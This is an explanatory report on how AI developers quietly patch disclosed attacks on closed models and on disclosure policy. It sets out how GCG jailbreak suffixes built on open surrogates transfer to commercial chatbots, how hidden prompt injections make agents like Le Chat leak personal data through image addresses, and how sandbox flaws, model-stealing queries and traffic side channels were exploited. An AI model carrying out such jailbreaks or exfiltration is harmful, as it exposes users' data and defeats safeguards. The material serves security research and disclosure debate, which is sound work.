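# Silent patching and how developers respond to disclosed attacks on closed AI models

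## How attacks built on open models reach closed systems

A silent patch is a change that an AI developer makes to stop a reported attack without publicly linking the change to the report. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what its safeguards should block. Researchers often develop a jailbreak on a model they can download and study, then find that it also works on a commercial system they can reach only over the internet. The company's response can change the system the researchers tested, which also affects the evidence for their findings.

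### Why access to weights helps

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect. The weights are billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only through its developer's app or programming interface (API).

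*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) calls the two levels of access white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, its architecture and the gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can send text and read the reply.

Suppose a researcher wants a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request it normally refuses. In a chat window they can guess, read the refusal and guess again, but a hopeless guess and a near miss may well produce the same refusal. With the weights they can compute how close each guess came. The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It looks for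 a suffix *s* that makes the following quantity small:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{j} \log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s)$$

Here *x_j* is a harmful request, *y_j* is an opening phrase that agrees to it, and *p_m* is the probability that model *m* gives to that phrase when the suffix follows the request. The search targets only the opening because a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. Text comes in discrete units called tokens, so the search cannot adjust a suffix by tiny amounts. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement tokens, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Summing over many requests pushes the search towards a universal suffix, one that works across many kinds of request, and summing over several models makes the suffix more likely to work on a model outside the set.

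The gradient may matter less than this suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based suggestions with random ones, the search did about as well on the small open model Qwen3-4B (roughly 33% success against 25%). The random version still needed the model's probabilities to score its candidates, and a chat window does not show those. A black-box method, in which a second language model writes and revises attacks in ordinary prose, did better than GCG on the same model, at about 45% against 24%. Access to weights is therefore one route to an automated attack, though not always the best one, and it reliably lets attackers practise out of the developer's sight.

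A surrogate is an open-weight model that stands in for a closed one, and a transfer attack is an attack developed on one model that also works on another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes using surrogates as the typical way to attack closed models, although its own simulation moved prompts from one Qwen model to a larger one, both open.

### The layers of a hosted system

A transfer attack on a commercial product has to work against a whole system, of which the model is only one part. The provider ties each request to an account, which it can limit, monitor or close. A classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, may block the request before the main model processes it. If the provider runs several models under one product name, a router may choose between them. The provider usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's text. The model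 then generates an answer under API settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Another classifier may screen the answer. Providers differ in which of these components they use, and they can change any one without changing the others.

Outsiders see only the combined behaviour of a closed model and the filters and settings around it. When Zou and colleagues attacked Claude, its chat interface often returned nothing. They inferred that a content filter was screening the text first, and noted that the API did not seem to have it. They also found that Google's PaLM-2 gave harmful answers more often at its default temperature than at a setting without randomness. On the project's web page, they warned that ChatGPT might behave differently through the API and on the public site.

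An outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model refused, a classifier intervened, or the request went to a different model. If an attack that worked in June fails in July, the outsider also cannot tell whether anyone altered the weights, because something else may have changed or the result may have varied by chance.

### The 2023 study

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zou and colleagues had broken Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The team had not started with commercial systems in mind and was surprised that the attack worked.

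For the transfer experiment, the team ran GCG on the 7B and 13B sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Two runs over 25 harmful requests produced two suffixes. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. The team then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test and judging rule. Here, an attempt succeeded if the model made a reasonable effort to do what the request asked, and deciding this could require human judgement.

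The lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) give success rates of 87% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2, 48% for Claude 1 and 2% for Claude 2. These figures are correctly rounded from one row of the paper's results, which counts a request as broken if any of three short suffixes works, or a longer one that joins them together. The rates for a single short suffix are much lower.

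| Closed model | No attack | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's abstract mentions only Vicuna, but the headline numbers also depend on Guanaco. This matters a great deal for Claude 1, where the Vicuna suffixes alone succeeded 2.6% of the time. PaLM-2 was at a further disadvantage because the team sampled eight answers for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. With four suffixes, the attack had up to 32 chances per request. The figures in the paper's text also differ from its table in places. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while another gives "up to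 84%" for both. The table is the safer source because it includes the counting method.

One suffix, found using a pair of small open models and without access to GPT-4, raised GPT-4's rate of compliance from 8% to about 34%. A little human help raised the rates further. One author spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. Claude 2 also complied in at least one example, after a short preparatory exchange that the researchers wrote by hand.

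### What the companies knew, and what they said

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They seem to have given short notice. Metz (2023) wrote in The New York Times that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods "earlier in the week", and the paper came out on Thursday 27 July 2023. That same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and reported that it worked exactly as the researchers had described.

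By the following week, each company had apparently blocked the exploits in the paper, meaning the specific inputs shown to work. WIRED reported this without attributing it to anyone. Fast Company Middle East took its account from WIRED, so it is not independent confirmation. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, meanwhile sent WIRED new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and said the team had thousands more, so the method still worked even though the companies had blocked individual strings.

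None of the companies disputed the finding in the statements quoted in the press. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong thanked the researchers and told WIRED that the company was working on ways to spot unusual patterns of activity, continuous adversarial testing, and "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses". Google's Elijah Lawal called it an issue across language models and said that Bard already had important guardrails, which Google would keep improving. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told The New York Times that "there is more work to be done", and told WIRED that the company was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the base model and additional layers of defence.

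These replies are cooperative and fairly informative for press statements, but no company described a specific change, said when it made one, or identified which layer it changed. In August 2023, someone who wanted to know what had become of the attack on ChatGPT could rely only on one unattributed sentence in a magazine and whatever they could learn by trying the strings themselves.

The researchers expected the strings to stop working but published their work anyway. They reasoned that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would find them. Hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the added harm to be small for the time being. They expected the risk to grow once language models began to take actions on their own, and wanted people to know about the problem before then. Publication may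 add more harm than they assumed, since an automated method can produce far more attacks than people can write by hand. Still, neither the companies nor anyone else could have judged the method from a handful of strings.

### Transfer to newer models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) still cites the 2023 rates as evidence that attackers can use open models to attack closed ones. That claim needs qualifying for current systems, and how broadly such attacks ever transferred is disputed.

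*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG succeeds about 98% of the time against GPT-3.5, 13% against GPT-4o and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models mostly resist the method, but GPT-3.5 is still highly vulnerable to it, whether or not the original attack strings still work.

Hofer and colleagues found much the same with a different kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while doing something else. They took suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on other models. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate was 25% for suffixes that targeted one task and 36% for universal ones. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was below 2% for both kinds of suffix. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for the universal suffixes.

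Attack images also transfer poorly to closed models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the surrogate for crafting an attack image. With the image, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between surrogate and target, but this was not tested with a larger surrogate for lack of computing power. Because about a quarter of the test requests succeeded on GPT-5 without an attack, the 26% rate is not evidence that the attack worked.

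*JailBound* (2026) reports higher success rates. Prompts found on the open model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average 17.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% against GPT-5.1 and 47.5% against Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between these figures and those of Hofer and colleagues is too large to be noise, but the tests were too different for their results to be averaged. Hofer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if an agent carried out a specific unauthorised action, while *JailBound* measured jailbreaks and used a larger surrogate and a different search. Together, the studies suggest that suffixes from small open models now mostly fail against leading closed systems, though at least one newer method still succeeds fairly often. The newest closed models in these transfer tests came out in late 2025, so the results do not show how this year's flagships would fare.

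Researchers only partly understand why attacks transfer. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna was in effect distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its outputs. Consistent with this, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. It also found that distilling the target into the surrogate improves transfer, even when the training data contains none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

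Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of four open models using the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activity further away from refusal transferred more often. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Only a closed model's developer can run this analysis on it, because the API does not expose the model's internal activity.

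A second limit is that outsiders can't tell which layer of a closed system stopped an attack. A low transfer rate may mean that the model's weights have become more robust, or that a classifier has learned to recognise gibberish.

### Ways to disclose, and ways to respond

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher with a working attack tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. In full publication, the researcher releases the details publicly, with or without warning the vendor. In non-disclosure, the researcher keeps the details private, by choice or because a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) requires it.

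Real cases mix different kinds of disclosure. Zou and colleagues notified the companies before publishing, apparently only days ahead, and there is no mention of an agreed delay in the paper or the press reports. They described their release as full disclosure and published the method and code, but Metz reported that they had held back some of the suffixes.

A more recent paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), offers a comparison, although its participants attacked the models directly instead of building attacks on a surrogate. It describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and had transferred to no closed model. They sent each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.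 This caution is probably sensible, but it means that the public cannot see the attacks that might affect closed systems.

Developers have responded to disclosed attacks in four main ways. They may quietly fix the demonstrated attack. They may invoke their terms of service, which can lead to warnings or account bans for testers. They may object that the test does not reflect the real system, normal use or actual risk. Or they may direct reports to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws and may require confidentiality in return. A company can do several of these at once, and its choice affects how much anyone else can later check.

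## What counts as a silent patch, and the case for and against silence

A quiet fix is the hardest of the four responses for outsiders to study. They can also easily suspect one where none exists, because closed systems change for many other reasons.

### Three conditions

A change to an AI product is a silent patch if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer changed the product's behaviour because of a report of an attack.
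2. Nothing public links the change to the report.
3. The product keeps its name, so people who use it get the changed version without choosing it.

The first condition is about cause, and it excludes ordinary retraining. A developer may retrain a model to make it better at mathematics and never notice that an old jailbreak has stopped working on it. Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of the cause, so they infer it from timing, which can mislead. A developer that had already found the flaw independently might release its fix in the same week a report arrives.

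Under the second condition, a statement by the developer counts as a link and makes the change an announced fix, whether it appears in a security advisory, release notes or a reply to a journalist. A statement by the researcher who reported the attack also counts, since that person has usually heard back from the developer. An outsider's remark that an attack no longer works does not count, because the outsider has seen only the change and is guessing at the cause.

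A fix is therefore not a silent patch if the researcher announces it, even if the developer says nothing. In 2023, for instance, the security blog Embrace The Red reported that Anthropic had fixed a data leak in Claude. *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* dates the fix to within two weeks, but it qualifies its description of the change with "As far as I can tell". Readers learned roughly when Claude had changed, but had only an informed guess about how.

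The third condition excludes retiring a model. When a developer withdraws a model, nobody can run attacks on it any more, but anyone who tries to use it can see that it is gone.

| Change | Caused by a report? | Public link to the report? | Same product name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent patch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Announced fix | Yes | Yes, from the developer | Usually |
| Researcher-announced fix | Yes | Yes, from the researcher only | Usually |
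| Ordinary retraining | No | Nothing to link | Often |
| Retirement | Usually not | Usually nothing to link | No |

Anyone who publishes proof that a patch was silent also connects it to the attack it addresses, so under this definition the patch stops being silent. Silence is better treated as a period that starts when the developer makes the change and ends when someone publishes the connection. In every well-documented case the silence has ended, so the number of these cases is a poor guide to how common silent patching is.

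A 2023 case involving Writer, a company that sells AI writing tools to businesses, comes close to meeting all three conditions. The attack was not developed on an open-weight model. Writer's security team and chief technology officer received a report of a data leak on 29 November, with a video demonstration (Willison, 2023). On 5 December Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue. By 18 December the routes for leaking data appeared to have been closed, and Willison hoped the company would publish details. The timing makes the report a likely cause of the change, despite Writer's earlier reply.

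### Imprompter and Le Chat

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used open-weight models to develop an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser. Like the 2023 suffix attack, it used a model's weights to search for an effective input. The search turned a readable malicious instruction into text that looks meaningless to a person but that the model still follows. A victim who pasted the text into a chat would not know what it did.

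The attack on Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral AI, exploited how chat interfaces display images. When a model's answer refers to an image on the web, the interface fetches it. The malicious text made the model pick personal details out of the conversation and write them into an image address on the attacker's server. When the interface tried to load the image, it sent the details to that server without the user clicking anything. Black Hat MEA's *An AI prompt that extracts personal data from chatbots* reports an 80% success rate on Le Chat.

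The demonstrations ran on Le Chat with Mistral Nemo, a model whose weights Mistral has released. This made transfer much easier than in the 2023 study, where the surrogates and the targets were different models. After Fu and colleagues reported the attack in September 2024, Mistral changed the closed part of the system, which was the product around the model. It stopped Le Chat from rendering the images, and the same demonstration now produces only a placeholder. The model may still write the malicious address, but the interface no longer loads it.

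According to the security company Bitdefender, Mistral called the flaw a "medium-severity issue" and fixed it on 13 September. Black Hat MEA noted that Mistral also confirmed the fix to WIRED, so the fix was announced, though in answer to a journalist. That answer was more informative than the companies' replies in 2023, because the public learned the date of the change and which layer it affected.

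The patch had been silent for about five weeks, though. Until Fu and colleagues posted their paper on 19 October, a Le Chat user who saw a placeholder instead of a picture had no explanation for it. Mistral didn't add an explanation to its own records later, either. Mistral AI's *Security advisories* lists two entries, the older from March 2026. The patch might well have stayed silent if the researchers had kept quiet and no journalist had called.

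The attack also worked on the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. Its developers said in a statement that they take security seriously, but did not comment on the flaw. If the attack has since stopped working there, outsiders can't tell whether the report was the reason.

### A fix that the paper itself documents

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent their queries directly to closed models, with no open-weight surrogate, so the case serves only as a comparison. They were after part of the model itself. To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the last step it multiplies an internal vector *g(x)*, which depends on the prompt *x*, by a fixed matrix *W*:

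$$z = W\,g(x)$$

The list of scores *z* has one entry per token, typically tens of thousands. The internal vector is much shorter, with a length *h*, called the hidden dimension. Every possible *z* is a combination of the *h* columns of *W*, so the score lists occupy only *h* independent directions. An attacker who collects the scores for more than *h* different prompts can count those directions to learn *h*, which companies often keep secret. The same calculation recovers *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

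Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire projection matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions are 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its full projection matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

The attack depended on details of the scores that the APIs revealed and on options for adjusting those scores. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, and the paper records this, so the second condition isn't met. The case falls somewhere between a developer-announced fix and a researcher-announced one, since employees of both companies co-wrote the paper. A fix of this kind would also have been hard to hide. Customers write programs that rely on an API's documented options, and they complain when removing an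 option breaks some of those programs. A developer faces no such complaints when it adjusts a classifier or retrains a model to refuse one more type of request.

### The Claude Code fixes

Two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offer a comparison from conventional software. Neither came from an attack developed on an open-weight model. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can confine its commands to a sandbox, where a filter allows outgoing traffic only to hosts the user has approved. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that the filter could mistake a malformed address for an approved one, and the computer would then connect to a different host. An attacker who had already planted instructions for the agent could have used this to send out passwords and other data.

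SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports both Guan's account and Anthropic's. Guan said the flaw existed from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until version 2.1.90 came out in April 2026. He reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty, and the company marked his report as a duplicate. Anthropic assigned no CVE (a public identifier for a known software vulnerability) and did not mention the flaw in its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own security team had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it on 3 April. It said the fix entered a public code repository on 27 March and shipped in version 2.1.88 on 31 March.

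If Anthropic is right, the report did not cause the change, so despite the headline this was a security fix without a security notice rather than a silent patch in the sense used here. That may be just as bad for users. The two sides disagree about which version first contained the fix, but this hardly affects the question of cause, because the repository is public and anyone can check whether the code changed a week before the report. If the flaw had been in a hosted model, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's account.

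An earlier flaw in the same sandbox fails a different condition. A setting that users would have expected to block all traffic instead allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which thanks the person who reported the flaw and so publicly links the fix to the report. However, the advisory covers sandbox-runtime, a software library that Claude Code uses but most of its users have probably never heard of. The release note for the repaired version of Claude Code mentioned a change to the handling of network names but no security problem. Guan complained to SecurityWeek that a team relying on the setting for those five weeks had "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off".

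Anthropic has given notice of other flaws in Claude Code, even when most users did not need to act. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* records a sandbox escape that received a CVE for Claude Code itself. ToolsLib's *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861* describes another, whose advisory said that users on automatic updates already had the fix. But users depended on others for news of the flaw that Guan reported. Thailand's national cybersecurity team advised people to update in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, which gives SecurityWeek as its source.

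### The argument for silence

A developer has an obvious interest in not advertising its flaws, but there is also a case for silence that rests on users' safety:

1. Users of a hosted service need do nothing to receive a fix.
2. Notice before the fix helps attackers.
3. Notice after the fix points attackers to variants that the fix misses.
4. So silence protects users.

The case for silence holds only if a notice is of little use to anyone but attackers. Its first premise is supposed to guarantee this. With ordinary software, a notice prompts people to install an update, and the benefit of millions of people updating outweighs the help it gives attackers. With a hosted service, the developer updates everyone at once, so that benefit disappears and only the help to attackers remains.

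This reasoning doesn't hold for Claude Code users who have turned off automatic updates. They keep the flawed version until they find a reason to replace it, so silence leaves them exposed. The same is true of customers who run an AI company's software on their own machines. Mistral AI (2026) published a high-severity advisory in March urging such customers to install a patch. The first premise is true only of systems that the developer runs itself, and the rest of the argument should be judged on those.

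### Before and after a fix

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, which is also the reason for coordinated disclosure, but it supports silence only until a fix holds. After that, a notice no longer gives attackers a way into the repaired system. Fu and colleagues waited about five weeks after Mistral's fix, which seems ample for a change that removed the image-loading route altogether.

A defender of silence can fairly reply that developers often do not know whether a fix holds. In 2023 OpenAI began to block the same image-loading route in ChatGPT, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called the fix "not perfect". Anthropic closed the route in Claude on the web in 2023, but in December 2024 Willison (2024) relayed a researcher's report that it had now fixed the same kind of leak in Claude's iOS app. An announcement in 2023 could have prompted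 someone to test the app for the same problem.

Yet silence did little to hide these gaps. Embrace The Red demonstrated the ChatGPT leak live one day, and by the next morning had noticed the fix and worked out some of its limits. Anyone who uses an exploit regularly will notice just as quickly that it has stopped working. Developers can also rarely be certain about a fix, so if uncertainty justified silence, they could stay silent forever.

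There is some evidence for the third premise. Google has published an account of its defences against prompt injection, including a filter that stops its Gemini chatbot from loading external images. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx studied the account and pointed out that the filter stops leaks that need no click, but an attacker can still try to get the user to click on a link. The public description helped them find this variant, which they reported to Google, though other outsiders might not have.

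The argument that a notice helps attackers is weaker for attacks developed on open-weight models. An attacker with a surrogate model can keep producing variants without any notice from the developer, as Kolter's new strings showed in 2023. Anyone who could run the published code would have learned very little from a notice at that point that they couldn't learn by running the search again.

Silence would still keep the weakness from people who had never heard of it. Some of them might be attackers, though nobody knows how many. A developer can reduce the risk of informing them by publishing less detail. Customers can learn what they need to know from a notice such as "We no longer load external images in Le Chat", which contains no exploit. A notice is more dangerous if the developer has only blocked one demonstrated input, as with the repeated-word attack that extracted training data from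 ChatGPT in 2023, because variants of the attack probably still work. The third premise is then a decent reason to withhold details for a while, but the developer also has more work to do on the fix.

### What customers need to know about the past

A fix protects users from future leaks but does nothing about data that has already leaked, and customers who never hear of the flaw have no reason to check whether theirs did. A company whose staff had pasted client records into Le Chat in August 2024 might have wanted to know that a chat could have leaked them, and it might have had to warn the clients. The first premise wrongly assumes that installing an update is the only thing a user could want to do.

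The developer might reply that it found no abuse in its logs, so a notice would only cause alarm. For Imprompter, Bitdefender reported no evidence that criminals had used the technique. But the developer is judging its own exposure, and customers may be unable to check. Adversa AI's *Mistral Le Chat Agent Security Risks* found no public documentation of activity logs detailed enough for an organisation to review what its Le Chat agents had done. Adversa sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and undocumented logs may exist. Still, a customer without logs has to rely on the developer to learn of past exposure.

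The same argument arose earlier in cloud computing. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud providers used to disclose flaws they had found and fixed only if customers had to act. They assumed that people with nothing to install needed no further information to stay safe. In June 2024 Microsoft gave up that position and announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to do anything.

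The rules of the CVE programme had recently moved in the same direction. Organisations that assign CVEs should now disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier. Microsoft stressed the word "or", which makes significant harm a sufficient reason even if the supplier has already fixed everything. The risk assessment criterion covers customers who want to know whether the flaw affected them before it was fixed. However, the rules only recommend disclosure, and the supplier decides what counts as significant.

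Microsoft also addressed the worry that such notices would overwhelm customers with flaws they can't act on. It added a column to its public list of flaws showing whether the customer needs to do anything, and a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, so people can filter them out. This greatly weakens the objection that the notices cause needless alarm.

Microsoft has since applied the policy to an AI product. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data through a malicious email, and told customers that it had already fixed the flaw and they didn't need to do anything. Under the old rule, Microsoft would have told them nothing. But the policy covers only critical flaws, and developers rate the flaws themselves (Mistral rated Imprompter as medium), so a developer following the policy could still silently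 patch anything it rated below critical.

Mistral AI's present policy is closer to the old cloud rule. The company publishes advisories for problems that "can require customer review or action". "Review" could include checking for past leaks, in which case the policy would cover Imprompter today. Both advisories so far concern software that customers had installed themselves, but two cases are too few to show how the company interprets the rule.

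All of this applies much less to jailbreaks. When someone gets a closed model to explain how to make a weapon, no other customer's data leaks, and there may be nobody to warn about past exposure. The exceptions are businesses that built products on the model and relied on its refusals. They may need to know that the refusals failed for a time and to check what their own products told people. For a plain jailbreak of a consumer chatbot, the first premise mostly holds, so the case against silence has to rest on the needs of other developers whose models have the same weakness and, as later sections discuss, of researchers who want to check the finding.

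### Who else has the same weakness

The kind of weakness found in Le Chat was already known by October 2024. Four months earlier, Willison (2024) had described the same image-loading leak in GitHub Copilot Chat as "the same vulnerability we see time and time again". His earlier examples were ChatGPT, Writer, Amazon Q, and Google's Bard and NotebookLM. The fix was also known, since GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from loading images from untrusted sites. When Mistral made a similar change, Willison (2024) said that all chat interfaces should do the same.

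If each of these companies had fixed its product and told no one, the next company would have had to discover the problem itself, most likely after somebody had attacked its users. Instead, much of the information spread because researchers published it, though it did not reach everyone. In 2025 the AI security company PromptArmor found the same weakness in HuggingChat, the chat product of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. PromptArmor reported the flaw, got no response, and published its findings to warn users.

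Publicity also doesn't always get a whole class of weakness fixed. After Mistral closed the image route in Le Chat, 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection* described another way to extract conversations, using instructions hidden in an email. Although Mistral knew about the first route, it either did not find the second in time or did not close it.

A developer that prefers silence can reasonably reply that it could warn its competitors privately, giving them the information they need without telling attackers anything. This depends on the competitors listening, which one large disclosure in 2025 tested.

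### One report, 28 providers

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) studies a flaw in how AI companies send their answers over the network. It is not an attack on a model and was not developed on open weights, but it is useful here because many companies received essentially the same report at about the same time.

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is about as long as the original plus a constant. Someone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can see the size and timing of each packet. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to tell from this pattern whether a user had asked about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models, using 100 phrasings of the target question and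 11,716 unrelated questions.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on a measure that reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target conversation with no false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but only 12 models in its own results exceed that.) In a projection where only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could still pick out at least a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms for the same 17 models. The projection extrapolates far beyond the test results, as they acknowledge, and real traffic would be messier.

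Beginning in June 2025 they notified 28 providers. The models they tested came from only 11 hosting companies, so the list of recipients must have been wider, unless the paper has confused the number of providers with the number of models. By November the replies looked like this:

| Provider | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mitigated in August 2025 |
| xAI | Addressed in August 2025 |
| Mistral | Deployed fixes in September 2025 |
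| Microsoft | Rated the risk moderate and deployed fixes in October 2025 |
| Others, not named | Declined to fix it, for various reasons |
| Several more, not named | Did not respond, despite repeated follow-ups |

Private notice led four large providers to change their systems before the public knew of the attack, and the fixes took between two and four months. The second premise supports this kind of delay, which lasted five months before publication. But customers of the providers that refused or never answered remained exposed, and they had no way to find out until November. A developer that quietly warned its competitors would probably get the same mix of responses, and if it then stayed silent for good, customers of the unresponsive competitors would never learn of the problem.

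The four fixes were silent patches until the paper came out, though OpenAI's was a partial exception. OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, so that packet sizes would reveal less. McDonald and Bar Or trace this to a change in OpenAI's public code titled "Adds gpt-5 and new api features". The title doesn't mention security, but OpenAI's documentation of the new option describes it as a defence against side-channel attacks. A careful reader could have learned the purpose of the change in August, but not that somebody had reported a working attack in June.

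The fixes were also incomplete, which bears on the third premise. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably removed the practical risk for now, but warned that better attacks could bring it back. They still published their code and their measurements of what each defence leaves exposed. These give a good starting point to anyone looking for a variant of the attack, and to any provider that wants a better defence than padding.

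They did not publish a list of who refused. Customers of the other two dozen providers can look up whether the paper found their provider's model vulnerable, if it was among the 28 tested. But they cannot tell whether the company later fixed the problem, decided not to fix it or never opened the email.

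## Blocking a demonstrated attack and removing the weakness behind it

Random padding made Whisper Leak less accurate, but packet sizes still revealed something about the conversation. Many fixes to AI products similarly stop the demonstrated attack but leave in place at least part of what made it possible.

Each exploit relies on a weakness, a property of the system that lets that input and variants of it work. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post by researchers who did so in 2023, explains the difference with an old attack on websites. An attacker types a database command into the username box, and a badly written program runs it. A firewall that drops any request containing that command stops the exploit, but the weakness remains until a programmer rewrites the code, because the program will still run other commands typed into the box.

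Developers of language models have no faulty line of code to rewrite, so they can choose from roughly four kinds of fix, and they often combine them.

| Fix | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost to legitimate users | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Inputs that match a written rule | Inputs the rule's author did not foresee | Occasional refusals of harmless text that matches | A prompt refusal or error, usually the same each time |
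| Classifier trained on examples | The reported attack and many variants | Attacks unlike the examples | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks | Refusals that look much like the model's own |
| Retraining | Kinds of attack that the new training covers | Knowledge and habits that the training only suppresses | More refusals, and possibly changes on unrelated tasks | Different answers, sometimes under a new version name |
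| Removal of an API feature | Every exploit that needs the feature | Other routes to the same weakness | Loss of the feature, and programs that stop working | Error messages and changed documentation |

Mistral's decision to stop loading images in Le Chat belongs in the last row, although it concerned an app and not an API. It closed the image route regardless of what the malicious text looked like. A pattern filter takes much less work, and a narrow one rarely disrupts ordinary use, though it might block a request from a programmer who pastes in a log file full of identical entries. The best-documented pattern filter targeted an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised in training.

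### The repeated-word attack

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measures how much training text an attacker can extract from a model. The researchers developed their measurements on open models but found the attack directly on ChatGPT, by chance, while working on another paper. The attack is therefore not a transfer attack and serves here as a comparison.

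They called a string *x* from the training data extractable if an attacker who has never seen that data can construct a prompt *p* that makes the model produce *x* word for word:

$$\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$$

The hard part is checking that the output is training text. Nasr and colleagues started with nine models whose developers had published both weights and training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched its training data for matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens. To set this threshold, they checked news articles written after the datasets were compiled, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that length. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the models' output was copied.

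For models with secret training data, the researchers used a substitute, a nine-terabyte collection of web text merged from four large public datasets. ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 Turbo version, looked very safe by this measure because only 0.02% of its output matched the collection, less than for any of the open models.

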